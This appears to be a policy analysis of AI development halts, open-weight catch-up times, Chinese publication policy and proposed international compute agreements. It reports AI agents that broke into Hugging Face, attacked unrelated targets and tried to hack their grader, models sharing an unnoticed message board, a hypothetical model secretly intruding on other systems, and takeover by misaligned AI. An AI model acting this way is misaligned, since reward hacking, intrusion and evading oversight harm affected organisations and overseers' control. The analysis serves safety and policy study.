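If the leading open-weight developer stopped publishing its weights, it would become a closed rival to the frontier developers. The United States might lose its lead, but Beijing could still order the company to turn its model off, and Washington could negotiate with Beijing about it.

If only one company closed its models, however, the delay would be short, because the next-best developer might still publish. Suppose the leading open-weight developer closes its models and the next one is 4 points behind it on the ECI. If both gain 2 points a month, an open-weight model reaches the level where the frontier stopped two months later than it otherwise would.

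Even if every Chinese company joined the halt, it might not buy much more time, because in early December 2026 the best American open-weight model was only 84 days further behind the public frontier than the best Chinese one. A halt covering all American companies would stop the American open-weight developers too, but not those in other countries, such as France's Mistral.

### Whether Beijing would stop publication

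In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the talks said any limits might apply only to future models. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the consultations were still going on in late July.

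Chinese legal scholars have proposed how such limits could work. At a roundtable organized by part of the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers: basic open-source technology would only have to be registered, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core technology that affects national security would generally not be published. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar publication of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws. Cheung and Wang think the tiered approach is gaining support, but it had not become law when they wrote in August.

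So far Beijing has let the releases continue. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, after the talks began, and of K3.1 Pro in November. In a July speech President Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness", though Webster points out that he also called for security, controllability and better safeguards against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance these aims.

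Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego said that China might decide, as the US had, that models with risks like those of Claude Mythos were too dangerous to release, especially openly (quoted in Shen 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Since then, Zhipu has published GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks on its own, while Moonshot says it removed hacking data before publishing K3.1 Pro. A developer can publish a model at the level where a halt freezes the frontier while trying to leave out the most dangerous skills.

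Two arguments that might reassure Chinese officials would weaken in a long halt. Chinese experts told Webster that American companies would probably encounter extraordinary dangers first, giving Beijing time to block a release. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing a very large model changes little, because few people have the hardware to misuse it at scale, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has stronger models. Once a Chinese company passed the level at which American companies had stopped, nobody would have tested the new capabilities before it did, and the United States would no longer have stronger models. Beijing would then have more reason to restrict publication than it does now.

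### Chinese responses to calls for a slowdown

Chinese opinion was divided when Elon Musk and others called for a pause in 2023. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the technology company iFlytek, told a forum in Boao that her company didn't want a stop or slowdown (China Daily, 2023). Several other experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported a pause and thought AI was advancing too fast, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

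Besides proposing a slowdown, Amodei's first essay asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on remote access to data centers. China's official reaction, in September 2026, was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over it.

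*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, presents the calls for a slowdown as commercial self-interest. One analyst said the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary technical lead into permanent barriers. Another argued that testing and audit requirements would burden smaller companies most. The newspaper pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a huge stock offering, and that Anthropic was still buying computing power and had not slowed its own work. Anthropic has since delayed a training run by six weeks, a small sacrifice that partly answers the criticism that it had not slowed down.

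The American government wasn't offering a slowdown either. Before his September summit with Xi, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that both leaders had rejected the idea. Her evidence for Xi's rejection was a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman's complaint about "fear-mongering". But according to the Global Times, the spokesman was answering a question about whether a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, so he may not have meant to rule out a slowdown.

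The clearest rejection came on December 2 at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's report of the event.

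The speakers were open to some limits. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. Gong wanted mandatory incident reporting, and the panel saw room for cooperation with the US, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

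Other Chinese statements have been more alarmed. A November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The essay and the planned legislation suggest that some of the Chinese leadership takes the danger seriously, but neither offers to halt development.

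Much of the Chinese criticism is about who would benefit from a slowdown. A joint halt today would leave Chinese companies months behind, and the American proposals include measures to keep them there. If the leading companies halted alone, Chinese companies would catch up. A joint halt at that point would keep the two sides level, which would probably make an agreement more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington.

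### An agreement that would bind followers

The most detailed plan for including followers is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they estimate it would last perhaps a couple of years, until the next country reached the same level.

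The proposed rules for a new training run depend on its total number of computing operations.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues set a cautiously low upper limit on training because nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can already download, took about four times as many operations to train as the limit allows.

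Governments would enforce the limits through monitored data centers, as in Barnett's plan. They would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor every group larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 could reach the lower limit in two weeks but would need about four years to reach the upper one.

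Any fixed cap on training would weaken as methods improved, so the agreement also restricts research. If computing needs fell 3-fold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. At 10-fold a year, this would take only 14 months. Progress can also be sudden, as when the Transformer alone cut computing needs about 7-fold. Without limits on research, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

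They would ban only research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would allow specialized systems such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

The plan would start by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join. Sanctions would follow, and governments could eventually take other steps to disrupt a dangerous project. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly combines export controls on outsiders with technical support for members. Under Aguirre's proposal, an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could lower the computing limit as methods improved.

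An agreement like this would stop followers from training stronger models, but it could not withdraw the weights they had already published. People could still run the smaller models on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues say a halt has to start before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise have to control the use of models too, which is more invasive. Developers may already have trained models that are dangerous for hacking.

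### Objections to the agreement

Critics doubt that governments could find all the chips. Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary very widely, which shows how little outsiders know. Scher and colleagues reply that advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a few manufacturers. Inspectors could combine sales records with data on electricity use and tips from insiders, and each side could rely on its own intelligence. This is a good answer for large data centers but less convincing for research, since a few people can develop a new method without leaving much evidence.

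A country might also sign the agreement and then break it. Because the chips would still exist, a government that openly withdrew could start a large training run quickly, a problem Scher and colleagues acknowledge. It could also save some of the work by starting from the strongest published weights. Destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries perhaps a decade or more to respond, but it would also end most of the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on monitoring and the threat of punishment. Their plan therefore depends on governments being willing to act within months of a violation.

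The agreement would also give governments considerable power over computing and researchers, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive for people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would be accepting new surveillance, and a council that starts with only two governments, to prevent a danger they consider distant.

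The proposal also has little political support, as Scher and colleagues admit. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions later. The US and China took a small step of this kind after the September summit by announcing a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of incidents, but by early December the status of both was unclear.

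### Pausing before there is an agreement

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to stop capability research first and negotiate afterward. Lifland argues that a pause would buy time and show China that the Americans were serious. The US would then try to negotiate an international slowdown, under either the group's own Plan A or Scher and colleagues' agreement, which the group calls Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence, the US would turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing to China while trying to slow China down.

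A real pause would answer the complaint that American companies ask for restraint without showing any. It would also put a deadline on the talks, since American negotiators would lose their lead in between a few months and a year, based on the catch-up times worked out earlier. Ten weeks after the September summit, the two governments had apparently not held a follow-up meeting on the much simpler matter of reporting incidents.

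China might also delay the talks while its companies caught up. The threat of Plan B would make delay riskier, because the Americans could resume work at any time. But Plan B also includes attempts to hold China back, which Chinese officials object to, so the threat could confirm their suspicions.

Others would slow the American companies without waiting for China. The US could do this immediately without inspecting anyone else's data centers, and Chinese companies may also slow if they depend on American progress. Amodei thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland agrees that domestic measures help, but he believes making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so on his view the US needs China's agreement. They disagree largely about how much time safety work needs, and on Amodei's view an extra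 year could be enough.

### A narrower agreement on publication

Governments that can't agree to stop development might still agree not to publish models above a certain level of capability. Chinese officials and scholars are already discussing limits on publication for reasons of their own, and such limits wouldn't require Chinese companies to stay behind American ones. An agreement would also be easy to check, because anyone can see when a model has been published, so inspectors wouldn't need access to data centers or researchers.

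The agreement would have to cover every country with a capable developer, and someone could still steal and publish a closed model's weights. It also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from taking the lead. But it could keep dangerous models from spreading irreversibly, which a halt by the leading developers alone cannot do.

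## What the time gained can be used for

Whether a few months is enough to matter depends on what the time is used for. People who say that a halt buys only as much time as the lag assume that it is too little. In the earlier examples, followers who were 4 months behind took about 4 to 10 months to catch up with leaders who kept their models on sale. The halt delayed the first arrival of a more distant danger by 4 months to several years.

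Defenders and negotiators must finish their work in roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier, while researchers trying to make a future model safe benefit from the whole delay in that model's first arrival.

| Use of the time | Rough time needed | Measure that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a misbehaving model did | 1–2 months once somebody notices | Catch-up time |
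| Patching a company's own software | Weeks to months | Catch-up time |
| Patching volunteer-run software | More than 7 months | Catch-up time |
| Building technology to verify an agreement | 1–2 years | Catch-up time |
| Greatly reducing the risk from misaligned AI | 1–2 years, according to Amodei | Delay in first arrival |
| Aligning superintelligence with high confidence | About 10 years, according to the AI Futures Project | Delay in first arrival |

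### Diagnosing a misbehaving model

According to Amodei, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, and METR published an investigation on August 26. Outsiders therefore had an account of what the agents had done within one to two months, much less time than open-weight models are likely to need to catch up.

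Noticing the problem took longer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and it discovered this only after the breach. A company can't diagnose a fault it hasn't noticed, but a halt would at least give its staff time to go back through old training records.

Finding out what a model did is also easier than finding out why. OpenAI could quickly remove the message board, but learning whether months of access to it had changed how the models behave elsewhere requires research. Nobody has published evidence on how long such research takes.

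### Patching software

Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to use a lead for defense. Anthropic started it on April 7, 2026, by giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix security flaws. In June, it invited about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic was withholding a release and had not halted research, but the defenders had the same deadline as in a halt, because they needed to fix the flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

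The partners quickly found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software by May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to these maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws that maintainers were still working on, which probably take longer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for up to 90 days to allow time for a patch, so a catch-up time of four months leaves room for one full 90-day period.

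The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of these results. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic's main explanation in May was that the 90 days had barely begun, but few patches followed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings in Anthropic's September records. By November there were 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

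Human review is the bottleneck. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that in October Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which left the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, reviewed 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

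The public count of fixes makes Glasswing look less useful than it was because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the 217 fixes in Anthropic's public records. Companies also used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were able to work this fast mostly because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

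Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on its own, about four months after Glasswing began. Those months helped companies with their own security engineers. Volunteer projects had barely started on their backlog by then and were still far behind in November, so money to pay people to check and write patches would probably have helped them more than another few months.

During a halt, the list of flaws that defenders have to work through would also grow more slowly. Each stronger model adds flaws that attackers might soon find. Mozilla, for example, found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

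### Alignment research

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave, so researchers can study the problem directly. He believes the extra year or two he hopes to gain could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong."

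Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expects the work to take many years, far longer than the American lead, even if AI systems speed it up. The group's recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, who works on the project, suggests spreading development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

Part of this disagreement is about the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent and that each extra year of research halves it. One year brings it to 10 percent and two years to 5, which is a great reduction, as Amodei says. Getting below 1 percent takes more than four years. The risk falls by almost 6 percentage points in the first six months, more than in the whole second year.

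Progress may be uneven. If researchers need a new theory that is of little use until it is complete, they could achieve almost nothing in six months.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, tries to estimate how long a delay is worthwhile. He assumes that safe superintelligence could prevent most deaths and other catastrophes, so each year without it means deaths and risks that it could have prevented. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 percent. Delay is then worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get.

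In the example above, that would justify a delay of four to seven years, far longer than a lead of a few months allows. This reasoning supports looking for more time, and also taking the few months available unless the halt does harm in some other way, such as by giving the lead to a less careful developer.

A halt by the leading companies could provide Amodei's year or two if followers depend on them enough. In the earlier example, the halt delayed a danger 12 points above the frozen level by 11.5 months if followers advanced on their own at half the frontier's rate, and by 25 months if they advanced at a quarter of it. No plausible rate gives the decade that the AI Futures Project wants.

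### Reaching an agreement

Negotiating during the halt could gain much more time if the talks succeed. The technology for two countries to monitor each other's data centers would take one to two years to develop, according to *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander's summary of the AI Futures Project's plan on Astral Codex Ten. That is longer than most of the catch-up times worked out earlier, so an agreement reached before followers caught up would have to start with cruder checks.

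Agreements also end. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project assumes that a country could hide about 1.5 percent of its chips, and estimates that the country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. Alexander concludes that governments should plan to finish what they want to do under an agreement within a decade or two.

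A halt might make a deal more likely even if nobody used the time for research. Carlsmith imagines a race in which the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so you may prefer to hold back too. Each side's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, and stopping first is evidence of good intentions. A halt wouldn't persuade a government that doesn't believe in the danger.

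### The lead as a budget

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives a rough draft of a plan for how a company might best use a small lead. It covers a situation called Plan C, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and can't count on governments to hold its competitors back. The company keeps developing stronger models until they can take over AI research and safety work. Then it pauses and uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy. It saves some of the lead because the models will also need time to do the work safely once they take it over.

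The reason for using the lead later is that better models make safety researchers faster. If AI triples their output, a four-month pause produces as much work as a year without AI help. An earlier four-month pause, when AI helped less, would produce less.

A company can use each month of its lead only once. Carlsmith calls pausing while still ahead "burning a lead", and notes that such a pause can last only as long as the lead does. A company that stays paused after that is "dropping out of the race". It can still do safety research and share it freely, but the research will only help if the developers who overtake it are willing to use the results. They are more likely to use safety methods that don't make their models slower or less capable.

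The available time can grow, however. Followers who depend on the frontier fall behind again after a temporary halt, so the leaders regain some of the time they used. The plan would also have AI systems help develop verification technology and demonstrate dangers to governments, which might persuade governments to provide more time.

American companies would give up almost nothing by slowing down if China's progress came mainly from stolen American models and methods. The plan suggests that they might then advance only as fast as China would have on its own, which would give them the most time overall.

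According to the plan, a lead of this size is unlikely to be enough, and a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan's advice. This supports Lifland's view that the American lead is too short for alignment, though the months may still be useful for other things.

### Halting early or just before the danger

The argument for saving the lead also favors halting late. Scott Alexander summarized an early version, the "surgical pause", in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, written after a 2023 debate among people worried about AI. The leading developers would stop just before building dangerous AI, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models. The pause would last slightly less than their lead, so if China were two years behind, it would last just under two years.

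The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country's breakout time, the time it would need to get a bomb, to at least a year, so that others could react if it broke the rules. One proposal for an AI pause would similarly set the permitted level of capability low enough that a well-funded team would need two or three years to get from there to a dangerous model.

A higher capability limit leaves less time because less progress remains before models become dangerous, and that progress may be the fastest because stronger models speed up research on their successors. In September 2026, the proposal's author thought some existing models were already too close to being dangerous, and favored destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Destroying those weights would not affect open-weight models that were already public.

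The simple model from earlier shows what is lost by halting late. If the numbers stay the same and the danger begins 12 points above today's frontier, the leaders can halt today or in five months, when they will be 2 points below it.

| Followers' independent rate as a share of the frontier's pace | Danger arrives after a halt today | Danger arrives after a halt in 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | 10 months from today | 10 months from today |
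| 0.5 | 17.5 months from today | 12.5 months from today |
| 0.25 | 31 months from today | 16 months from today |

If followers don't depend on the frontier, the danger arrives at the same time whether the halt is early or late. A late halt is then better for alignment research because it gives researchers stronger models to study. If followers do depend on the frontier, an early halt delays the danger much longer than a late one, because the leaders haven't yet shown them how to build models close to the dangerous level. So people who think Chinese companies mainly copy American ones have a good reason to want an early halt.

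A late halt also requires the leaders to know how close they are to danger. The uncertainty in Mythos Preview's ECI score spanned 8 points, or four months of progress in this example. A company aiming to stop 2 points short of a danger could easily pass it without realizing. Alexander reports that supporters of the surgical pause advise being very cautious about the timing of the danger and the size of the lead.

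Carlsmith favors restrictions that apply again at each new level of capability, rather than at a single chosen moment. Developers would go further only after meeting a safety standard, and the standards could change if developers outside the system were catching up. This would use the lead gradually and let regulators correct an early mistake.

### When an equally capable open-weight model appears

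Suppose a leading company discovers that its best model is secretly breaking into other companies' systems. The company shuts it down, the other leaders withdraw their strongest models, and all of them stop capability research. In the earlier example, followers who got half their speed from distillation would need 8 months to catch up after such a shutdown, so in the eighth month one of them publishes a model as capable as the one that was shut down.

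If researchers find the cause and a fix during the halt, the leaders can repair their models and turn them back on, and the follower can apply the fix before publishing its own model. Someone may still remove the fix from a downloaded copy, but they will face repaired models of equal ability running on far more chips, and software that defenders have had eight months to improve.

In the other version, nobody has found a fix and the leaders' models are still off. When the halt began, a few companies could shut down every copy of the most capable models, but the most capable model in use is now the open-weight one, and nobody can shut down all its copies. If it has the same fault, the leaders can either leave it as the strongest AI in use or restart models they know to be dangerous.

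The halt didn't cause this loss of control. Without it, followers would have published an equally capable model after 4 months, and by then the leaders would have had stronger models, perhaps with the same fault. The halt delayed the open-weight model by 4 months but also eliminated the leaders' advantage over it. Whether the delay was worth losing that advantage depends largely on how likely researchers were to find a fix in the extra months.

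To see how this varies, suppose that a fix is equally likely to turn up in any month of searching and takes m months on average. The chance of finding it within T months is then

chance = 1 − e^(−T/m)

| Average time to find a fix | Chance within 4 months (no halt) | Chance within 8 months (halt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | More than 99% |
| 3 months | 74% | 93% |
| 1 year | 28% | 49% |
| 5 years | 6% | 12% |

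The halt adds about 20 percentage points to the chance of fixing the fault in time if a fix takes between three months and a year on average. It adds little if the fault is very easy to fix, because researchers would probably have fixed it anyway, or if it is very hard. The table assumes that the companies would work just as hard on the fault without a halt. They might well put more people on it if capability research stopped, which would make the halt more valuable.

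An open-weight model as capable as the one that was shut down may not be equally misaligned. Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, and Carlsmith notes that one developer's failure may not be fully correlated with another's. The open-weight model might lack the fault that led to the shutdown, though it would be more likely to share it if its developer had copied the leader's training methods. A developer in a hurry might also introduce new faults.

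Differences between developers are less reassuring when several of them release their models' weights. If each open-weight model at this level independently has a 30 percent chance of a serious fault, the chance that at least one of three has such a fault is about 66 percent. A company could withdraw a faulty closed model, but a faulty open-weight model would remain available even if the other two were safe.

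The halted leaders can also defend against such a model. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The leaders would have their older models, most of their chips and perhaps the dangerous model itself, which they could study in a sealed data center. Opus 4.7 was useful for patching even though Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Defenders could also download the new open-weight model and use it to look for the flaws that attackers would find with it. They would still need enough people to check the findings and install the patches, which Glasswing has struggled with.
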